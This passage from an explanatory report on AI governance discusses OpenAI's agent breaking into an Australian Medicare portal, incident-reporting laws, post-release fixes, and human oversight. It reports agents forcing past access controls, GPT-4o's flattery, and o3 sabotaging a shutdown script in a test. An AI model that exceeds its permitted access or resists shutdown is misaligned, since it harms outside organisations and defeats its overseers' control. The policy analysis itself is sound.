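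Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began to search its old training and evaluation runs for other victims. Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November establish most of what happened next. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses Australian time. Some other accounts date the Medicare breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California.

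| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent broke into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
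| 14 September | The team began to test the claim and told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability" | Some of the agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the vulnerability | The same agency staff, at least |
| 19 September | Word reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity bodies and the AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach | The public |

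The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document it, and another 29 to write to the agency. The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days, when OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server but the server's owner did not. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because that delay was a failure of monitoring.

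OpenAI also chose the wrong channel. A security researcher who notices a weakness in a public website can reasonably write to a tip-off address, because nothing has happened yet, but OpenAI had to report that its own system had already used the weakness. Its email disclosed this but was presented as notice of a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent the next few days working out whether the vulnerability was real. A telephone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved most of that time. The agency is partly to blame, since it left an inbox for security warnings unread for a day and a half.

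In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports his explanation that the company delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

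Kwon told the committee that staff chose that inbox because they thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White reports that, in retrospect, he thought they should have gone directly to government officials. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That was easy to promise, because Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

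### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

No specific reporting duty plainly covered the Medicare breach. Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours (*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, The Straits Times, 2026), but they concern firms that suffer an intrusion, whereas OpenAI's system had carried one out. Australia's data breach scheme applies to organisations that hold personal information, and the agent does not appear to have obtained any. The G7 code of conduct asks developers to share information about incidents with governments, but it is voluntary and sets no deadline.

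It is also unclear whether post-release duties applied. OpenAI never meant to release this model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products. Yet the agent was working on the live internet, where it could harm an organisation that had never agreed to take part in a test. Whether OpenAI had put the model on sale made no difference to Services Australia. A reporting duty that began only on release would miss some of the incidents that outsiders most need to know about.

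Existing law may still have applied to the breach itself, even without a specific duty to report it. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, thinks AI companies that call for new regulation may not "know the extent to which they are regulated already", and considers existing cybersecurity frameworks directly relevant to them. When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports that his government plans to penalise AI companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

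California and the EU have put deadlines for reporting AI incidents into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as the software firm in the lending case. The table compares both laws with Japan's voluntary guidelines.

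| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Failures and incidents, with no threshold of severity |
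| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Once a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Timely", with no number of days |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if the danger is imminent | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Business customers and other stakeholders, but no regulator |
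| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Current edition dates from March 2026; not binding |

Article 73 is on hold in practice for the same reason as Article 72 on monitoring, but the reporting duty in Article 55 is already enforceable. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act suggests deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

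Probably none of these binding duties would have covered the Medicare breach. It killed or injured nobody, so it falls outside SB 53's provision on loss of control. It was far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent was not a high-risk system under EU law, and Article 55 is unlikely to apply to an unreleased model that broke into a server in Australia without causing serious harm.

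If OpenAI had owed Services Australia a notice within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Even that deadline would have started late, because deadlines in this field run from when a firm discovers or becomes aware of an incident. Since a firm that doesn't look for incidents has none to report, a reporting duty without a monitoring duty gives firms a reason to look less carefully.

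### Near misses and small incidents

Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who compared SB 53 and the EU AI Act and found that neither requires firms to report near misses. They also found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, or to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

OpenAI's agents illustrate the first two gaps. Agents tried and failed to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which was a near miss. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether outsiders should have been able to see them. Each event looks minor on its own, but OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had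 not intended. If a regulator had received brief reports of the first ten, it could have asked whether the agents generally tended to force their way past obstacles. Instead, OpenAI is looking for the pattern afterwards, spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records.

Reporting every near miss in detail would overwhelm everyone involved. A monthly list would take less work, with one line per near miss giving the date, the type of system, what it tried to do and what stopped it. Public databases already record some of this information. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Medicare breach, but the incident stayed private for three months.

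Schwab and colleagues found that existing reporting duties mostly "travel down channels borrowed from other regimes". If the lender's assistant mixes up two applicants' records and sends one person's bank details to the other, the lender has 72 hours to report the personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, provided it is likely to put the person at risk. The commissioner learns about a privacy failure at one lender, but nobody has to report that twenty other lenders' assistants use the same model, and the developer may not hear about the case at all. If the assistant instead undervalues a freelancer's income, nobody has to file an incident report, and her complaint is the only formal record of the fault.

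### Early reports are often wrong

Kwon has a fair reason for waiting. A firm that reports on the first day may misidentify the cause, name the wrong victims or raise a false alarm. If the software firm warned every lender that the assistant might be mixing up records, and a closer look then found a single typing error, lenders might have suspended a working system and kept applicants waiting needlessly. After two or three such warnings, lenders would stop reading them.

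In the Medicare case, though, waiting did not produce a reliable report. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Gibson reports that OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered the retrieval in between, or its staff may have used "credentials" in two senses. Either way, the agency received a report that was at least four weeks late and still needed an important correction.

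A notification can be useful before anyone can explain the incident. Services Australia needed to know which server the agent had entered and how, but not why the agent had behaved as it did. With that information, it could fix the vulnerability and check its own logs, which OpenAI could not see. Article 73 allows for this by letting a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. In the first report, the firm should separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, say when it will send the next update, and name someone who will answer the phone.

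How early to send a report depends on what the recipient would do with it. A warning that leads an agency to check its logs does little harm if it is wrong, so the sender can act on a reasonable suspicion. A warning that would shut down a hospital system needs better evidence, or at least a call between engineers first. Early reports are unreliable, which is a good reason to word them clearly and update them, but it does not justify waiting a month to tell the owner of a vulnerable server.

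### Whether publicity deters candour

The second common objection, that reporting an incident invites punishment, is harder to answer. OpenAI reported a breach that might otherwise never have come to light. Its executive then had to apologise to a parliamentary committee, experts called for the company's prosecution, and the prime minister complained, in the words of ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), that it "took too long to reveal the incident". Most of this criticism was about the delay, and it was fair, but another company's lawyers might still conclude that silence is safer.

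As an invented example, suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, while concealing it costs $50 million if somebody finds out. Concealment is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. Outsiders expose most of the AI failures that become public, but they are much less likely to notice an agent that enters a server for an hour, takes some statistics and leaves.

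Another OpenAI incident suggests how a company may behave when reporting is optional. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a wiki only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If the employees are right, fear of publicity did discourage disclosure. But the episode also supports a mandatory standard, because OpenAI did not volunteer the information when the decision was left to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting.

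Aviation offers one way to reduce the fear. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme that lets American pilots and others report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, many of them describing near misses that nobody else would have known about.

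The comparison has limits, because a pilot who admits to misreading an altimeter has little to gain from doing it again, whereas a company could use immunity to avoid penalties for carelessness that is profitable. Reports also cannot be kept confidential from the people who need the information. Services Australia had to know about the breach even if telling it harmed OpenAI's reputation, and an applicant whose bank details have gone to a stranger has to know so that she can protect her account.

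However, a regime can separate notification from publication. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information from them. A developer could therefore report an incident within 15 days without the report immediately becoming public. Under a similar arrangement in Australia, OpenAI would have told the agency and a regulator in August, and the public could have had a full account once the agency had fixed the vulnerability.

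## The duty to correct and update

Services Australia could repair its server once it knew about the vulnerability, but only OpenAI could change the agent that had exploited it. A firm that learns of a fault in a system it has released needs to make a corrective update, which is a change that removes or reduces the fault. Developers often release these updates together with new features, which makes it hard to tell which change had which effect.

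### What a firm can change after release

The assistant left two payments out of the freelancer's application because it classed them as one-off. The developer, the software firm and the lender could each do something about that.

| What changes | Who can change it | Typical speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers that training sets | Developer | Weeks or months | Every product that uses the new version | May alter behaviour that nobody meant to change |
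| Instructions: the standing text the model receives with each task | Software firm | Hours | One product | The model may ignore them or apply them too widely |
| Filters: separate checks on what goes in or comes out | Developer or software firm | Days | Everything that passes through the filter | Block some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones |
| Thresholds: the score or amount that triggers an action | Lender or software firm | Minutes | Usually one lender | Reduce one kind of error by increasing another |
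| Tool permissions: the data and programs the system may use | Software firm or lender | Minutes or hours | One product or one lender | Remove useful functions along with risky ones |

These speeds are rough and leave out testing. The quicker changes tend to work around a fault without removing it. The lender could cut the minimum income it requires from £1,900 to £1,700 a month within minutes, which would help some freelancers whose income the assistant understates. But the cut would also let in salaried applicants who actually earn £1,750 and may struggle to repay. The software firm could instruct the assistant to count irregular payments as income, but the assistant might then also count a loan from an applicant's brother.

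Retraining can remove the cause of a fault, but training a model to read bank statements better may also make its German worse or change how it responds to instructions that a customer spent months refining. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot correct copies that others have downloaded. It can only release a better version and ask them to switch.

A rollback is often the fastest way to change the weights if the developer has kept the old version ready to run, but it also brings back any faults the newer version had fixed. In April 2025, OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery with new instructions and then a rollback.

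### From a known fault to a working fix

The software firm should first try to reproduce the fault by running the freelancer's application again with the same model version, instructions and settings. If the assistant drops the payments in 18 of 20 runs, the engineers can compare a repaired version against that rate. If it never drops them, the firm's records may be incomplete, or the problem may lie in another program, such as the one that converts bank statements into text.

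To find the cause, the engineers change one component at a time. If the fault disappears with the old model and the March instructions, but persists with the March model and the old instructions, the March model is the likely cause. They should also test similar cases, because a fault that seems to affect freelancers may affect anyone with a large payment that doesn't recur, including employees with annual bonuses.

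The smallest change that deals with the cause is usually best, because it leaves the least to retest. The software firm cannot retrain the model, so it might report the fault to the developer and have a loan officer check every large payment that the assistant excludes.

The firm then tests the fix on the cases that failed and on a wider set that the system used to handle correctly. Some of the test cases should be new to the engineers who wrote the fix, or they may end up correcting the freelancer's file and little else. The firm should check especially for the opposite error, which here would be counting money that isn't income and approving loans that people cannot repay.

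Releasing the update in stages limits the damage from anything the tests missed, but only if the early stages include enough applications to reveal it. Suppose the fix introduces a new fault in one application in 500. The chance that the fault occurs at least once is about 18 percent in the first 100 applications and about 86 percent in the first 1,000, and reviewers still have to notice it. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends releasing medical software in stages, with stopping or rollback rules set in advance. Advance rules help because a team that has just spent a month on an update will be reluctant to withdraw it over ambiguous data.

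The software firm has to tell lenders what it changed and why, so that they can adjust their own checks. An update changes only future decisions, so everyone the lender wrongly refused between March and the repair remains refused unless somebody finds their files, runs them again and writes to them. This is the step a firm is most likely to skip, because engineers can close the fault without it.

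Finally, the firm has to check whether the fault has become rarer in real use. It should choose the sample size and the pass mark before the release.

### What "to a reasonable extent" could require

Japan's guidelines come close to stating a duty to correct. Under the safety principle, the two ministries that publish them ask every AI business to "update AI models to a reasonable extent". The phrase comes at the end of a passage about accurate and recent training data, so the ministries may have meant keeping models current more than repairing them. They set no deadline and don't define "reasonable", though they say efforts should take account of the risks and each business's resources.

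Four factors would make the phrase easier to apply: how severe the harm is, how often it happens, what a repair costs, and whether a good workaround exists. The table applies them to four possible faults in the lender's assistant.

| Fault | Severity | Frequency | Cost of full repair | Workaround | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads irregular income | Wrongful refusals, mostly reversible | Common among the self-employed | High, because it needs retraining | Good: staff check excluded payments | Workaround within days; review past refusals; retrain for the next version |
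| Mixes up two applicants' records | Serious, and nobody can undo the disclosure | About 1 in 100,000 uses | Unknown until someone finds the cause | Partial: compare names and account numbers | Add the comparison at once; stop automatic letters until engineers find the cause |
| Obeys hidden text in bank statements | Bad loans and fraud | Rare until the trick spreads | High | Fairly good: strip out hidden text | Strip it out at once; tell the developer and other customers |
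| Writes stilted letters | Trivial | Constant | Low | Staff edit them | Next routine update |

Frequency is the least stable of the four. If someone posts the hidden-text trick on a popular forum, a fault that affected one application a year could affect hundreds in a week. A firm therefore shouldn't delay correcting a fault because it is rare if people can exploit it deliberately.

Invented figures show how the cost comparison might work for the misread incomes. Suppose the software firm's customers process 60,000 applications a year, including 6,000 from self-employed people, and the March version raises the error rate for that group from 10 to 20 percent. If half of the 600 extra errors lead to wrongful refusals that cost the applicants £500 each, the annual harm is £150,000. A workaround that costs £20,000 and prevents 80 percent of that harm is clearly reasonable.

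The workaround leaves £30,000 of harm a year. If retraining costs the developer £1.5 million, retraining looks unreasonable for this one customer. But if 100 software firms have built similar products on the model, the remaining harm is £3 million a year, and retraining pays for itself within six months. Whether retraining is reasonable depends on whose losses the developer has to count. A developer that assesses each customer's complaint separately could reject all 100, even though their combined losses justify retraining.

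The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison for negligence in 1947, weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss. It is weak here because the developer estimates the cost of retraining but other people bear the loss, so a regulator would have to see the estimate and question it. The calculation also works better for financial losses than for violations of rights. If the assistant marked people down for their ethnicity, the expense of repair would not justify the lender leaving the fault in place.

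The ministries' reference to resources also needs to be read with care, because an applicant misjudged by a forty-person firm is no better off than one misjudged by a large one. A firm with limited resources should still act, though it can reasonably choose a cheap remedy, such as switching off the faulty feature.

### Approving changes in advance

A duty to correct can conflict with a duty to get approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change normally has to apply again. This protects patients from careless updates, but it also delays good ones and gives manufacturers a reason not to update an ageing model.

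The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, such as retraining a patient monitor on more data to reduce false alarms.
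- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and what results the version must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

A plan can allow automatic updates, or different updates for different hospitals, but the device has to keep its intended use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If the retrained monitor turned out to predict a patient's collapse, when the FDA had authorised it only to detect one, the manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising the new ability. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the devices.

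Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, is a real example. It analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and the company's plan allowed it to add the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The protocol required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse on two measures.

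Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of −1.2 to +9.1 points. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.7 points. Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. For the 29 patients with no recorded lung capacity, the software used the old version instead.

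The gain in sensitivity is three more patients out of 83, which could easily be chance. IMVARIA's own staff took part in the study, and they tested the update on the same patients whose data had supported the original authorisation. The 10-point margin is also generous, because in a large enough study a version that missed several more patients in every hundred could have passed the same comparison. Still, the company had to commit to a margin before it knew the result, and few developers of language models have done that in public.

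In the FDA's patient monitor example, the manufacturer also compares each new version with the original device as a further safeguard. If a manufacturer compared each update only with the previous one, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points of sensitivity might all pass, leaving the device 10 points worse. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun old patient data through an updated model and tell patients if the results differ, which is similar to reopening the freelancer's refusal.

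Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in 2022, and the FDA issued the current version of its non-binding guidance in August 2025. The plans remain optional. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4 percent). Use is growing in radiology, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the plans' public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include both, but a hospital choosing a device could not tell from the summaries.

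A plan permits a manufacturer to update its product but doesn't oblige it to, so IMVARIA could have left the first version on sale unchanged. The method also works only for products with a fairly narrow purpose, because nobody could list in advance every way a new general-purpose model might behave differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices but does not appear to have authorised any that use generative AI.

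The lender's assistant is narrow enough for such a plan. The software firm could agree with lenders that it may adjust how the assistant classifies payments if tests show that no group of applicants does more than 2 points worse than under the original version. Letting the assistant draft refusal letters would need separate approval. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

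### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla can update millions of cars over the internet, without garage visits. Its Autopilot system controls speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. In December 2023, after a long investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla agreed to the recall but not with the agency's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

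By the end of 2025 Tesla had installed the software remedy in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a garage visit rarely come close to that rate. But the rate measures only installation, and drivers may still be inattentive after the update.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to assess whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update. When it tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. Auto Dealer Today reported that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot were probably among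 the least likely to accept extra restrictions.

The test is stronger evidence than the crashes. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed, because it might have prevented forty others. To find out, NHTSA would need crash rates per mile of Autopilot use before and after the update, for similar drivers on similar roads. Tesla complicated this comparison by releasing further updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns. NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall. Nearly three years after the recall, it does not appear to have announced whether the remedy was adequate.

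Other software repairs have been easier to judge than the Autopilot update, which had to change how people behave. A power steering motor, for example, either assists the driver or doesn't. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, which the company had recalled and repaired remotely, Quartz (2026) reported. The agency could also count violations by Waymo's driverless taxis around school buses. It opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles after finding that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed a software remedy in November 2025, according to CBT News.

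The company that writes a fix should test it first, since it knows the system best, but somebody else should be able to repeat the test. NHTSA could repeat it because it could obtain cars with each version. The lender could do something similar by keeping a few hundred old applications that the software firm has never seen and running them through every update meant to fix misread incomes.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

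Some updates cause harm even when they work as intended. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, while others had come to treat it as a friend and found its replacement cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

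On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but on a service of ChatGPT's size that meant hundreds of thousands of people. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, so keeping the model available also carried risks.

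The best evidence that such changes can hurt people comes from Replika, an AI companion app. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) cites research in which active users rated their bond with the companion as closer than the one with their closest human friend. After an unannounced update in 2023 changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a Replika users' forum rose roughly fivefold. People who post in such a forum are probably more attached than most users, and their posts about distress are not clinical diagnoses. But the rise is hard to dismiss because it was large and closely followed the update.

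Retiring a model can also affect businesses. If the developer retires the model behind the lender's assistant, the software firm has to retest everything it built on that model, and nobody can rerun the freelancer's application on the version that rejected it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it spared these customers immediate disruption by keeping the model available through its programming interface for the time being.

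A developer cannot keep every old model running forever, since each one needs computers, staff and security repairs. The four factors suggest how it might retire one. Losing a model can seriously harm users who are attached to it, and longer notice and a way to export conversations cost little. If the old version is dangerous, the developer may have to shorten the notice and offer more support.

### Whether developers owe users a fiduciary duty

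The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that a developer can become a fiduciary for people who use its assistant over a long period. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it in that person's interest. The developer controls the assistant's behaviour and memory, while users cannot inspect the assistant's choices and come to rely on it. Lange concedes that these features are not sufficient, since employers also have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also have undertaken to act for the other person, and he argues that a developer does this by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned.

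Lange derives four duties. Loyalty forbids the developer to put its interest in keeping people engaged ahead of their welfare. Care requires it to look for harms that users cannot see. Candour requires it to give notice of important changes, with reasons and time to adjust. Good faith limits the grounds on which it may revise a system.

Lange's example of good faith is a developer that believes users are better off if its assistant resists their requests more often, and changes the assistant accordingly. The developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose business. Lange still considers this a wrong, because users never authorised the developer to reshape the assistant around its own view of their good. He makes exceptions for legal compliance, preventing abuse, and protecting children and third parties, provided the safety reason is the real one.

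By this standard, OpenAI breached the duty of candour when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and the fifteen days' notice it gave in 2026 was a modest improvement. The other duties are harder to apply. Some users loved GPT-4o for its constant affirmation, and Lange says that such flattery can breach both loyalty and candour. OpenAI would then have had a duty to remove a quality that some users had chosen and wanted to keep. Lange suggests that independent reviewers check a developer's judgement about when users' preferences are impaired. This would help with biased judgements, but the reviewers would still have to decide whether a lonely adult's attachment to a flattering chatbot deserves protection.

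In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised broader objections to a proposal to treat digital platforms generally as fiduciaries. They argued that a company that profits from users' attention has a built-in conflict of interest with them, that courts would struggle to enforce these duties at a large scale, and that the reassuring label of "fiduciary" might displace stronger regulation. Lange replies that his proposal covers only extended relationships and should complement regulation. This is only partly convincing, because he also says that a general-purpose assistant qualifies after months of ordinary use, which could cover a large share of ChatGPT's users. On the built-in conflict, he accepts the drastic consequence that a developer must stop the conflicted activity if it cannot separate its training from its interest in engagement.

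Much of what candour requires doesn't depend on the fiduciary theory. A legislature could require developers to give 90 days' notice before retiring a widely used model, with an exception for urgent safety problems. Compliance with such a rule would be easier to check than good faith, though the rule would not stop a developer from changing a system for bad reasons after giving proper notice.

The theory also offers little protection to people who never use the system. In the lending case the user is the loan officer, and Lange leaves workplace use an open question. The freelancer has no relationship with the developer, so a fiduciary duty to users would give her no claim to have the assistant corrected.

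## Human oversight and the power to stop a system

A developer may need months to retrain a model that misreads irregular income, and lenders keep deciding applications in the meantime. Until the model is fixed, either someone catches its mistakes one at a time or someone switches it off. Governments usually call both human oversight, a term that covers any arrangement that lets a person understand, override or halt a system. Different organisations usually do these two jobs.

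### Reviewing a decision and halting a system

A loan officer who reviews a recommendation before the refusal letter goes out can save one freelancer from a wrongful refusal, but the assistant will keep making the same mistake at every other lender. The software firm can stop the assistant for all its customers, and the developer or the cloud company that hosts the model can cut off every product that uses the model, but none of them sees the freelancer's file.

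A firm can easily have the power to review a system's individual outputs without the power to stop the system directly, or the reverse. A lender might assign an officer to every case but be able to turn the assistant off only by calling the software firm's help desk. The developer of a consumer chatbot can remove a model overnight, although nobody reviews its answers before users read them.

| What it takes | To review one decision | To halt the system |
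|---|---|---|
| Information | Output the officer can check against the bank statement, with excluded payments marked | A current list of every customer, version and agent in operation |
| Time | The letter waits until the officer approves it | The halt takes effect within a known time, including for tasks already under way |
| Control | An override that replaces the recommendation in every later step | Access that the firm can revoke centrally |
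| Authority | Officers can disagree without a manager's consent | Named people can order a halt at any hour |
| Testing | Managers plant wrong recommendations and count how many the officers catch | The firm rehearses a halt, including what its customers do next |

The lender can't build most of this itself. Its officers can see which payments the assistant excluded only if the software firm designed the screen to show them, and the firm needs a model that returns that detail reliably. An override also fails if the officer's correction changes the letter but leaves the old score in the file, because the next program that reads the file will use that score.

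The mechanism for stopping a system should operate outside the model. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 was told to allow the shutdown in 100 runs and sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of them. The setting was artificial and OpenAI has since replaced o3, but a firm that can revoke an agent's passwords and cut its network connection doesn't need to know whether newer models would also interfere.

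The most widely endorsed wording on stopping AI systems is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A 2024 revision expanded its principle on robustness, security and safety to cover systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Developers and others should have mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that such systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The OECD puts "capacity for human agency and oversight" under a separate principle, on human rights and democratic values, so it also treats stopping a system as more than an extension of review.

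The recommendation is not legally binding. It calls on everyone actively involved in a system's lifecycle to apply the principles "according to their respective roles", but does not specify who is responsible for the off switch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, once the Act's delayed high-risk rules apply.

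### Approving an agent's actions

When an AI system only recommends a decision on a freelancer's loan application, the loan officer has a natural chance to review the recommendation before acting on it. An agent could read the application, change the file and send the letter within seconds, so somebody has to decide in advance where it must wait for human review.

Singapore has published detailed advice on this in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends human approval for:

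- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task or choosing a delivery route twice the median length;
- anything the user adds, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

The refusal letter would need approval because it is a message, and probably also because it is a high-stakes decision. Requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose, because people stop reading requests that arrive all day, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically check each step.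 Its agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for example, shows a long database command alongside a plain explanation that the command will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. An engineer can judge this explanation far more easily than the raw command, but if the agent writes it, the explanation may not match the command. For anything important, a separate program should at least check whether the command can alter data.

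IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if the supervisor is unreachable. This default works better for a payment than for a car in the middle of a junction, where failing to act can be dangerous.

Japan's guidelines contain less on approvals. In version 1.2, MIC and METI, the two ministries responsible for them, define an AI agent for the first time. Under the heading of fairness, they ask businesses to consider "timely human interventions" to prevent unfair results. They also suggest that reviewers work out the grounds for a judgement independently before approving it. The common principles do not list actions that need approval. According to Oh-Ebashi, the appendix adds "least-privilege" settings, which give an agent only the access its task needs, and mechanisms that incorporate human judgement.

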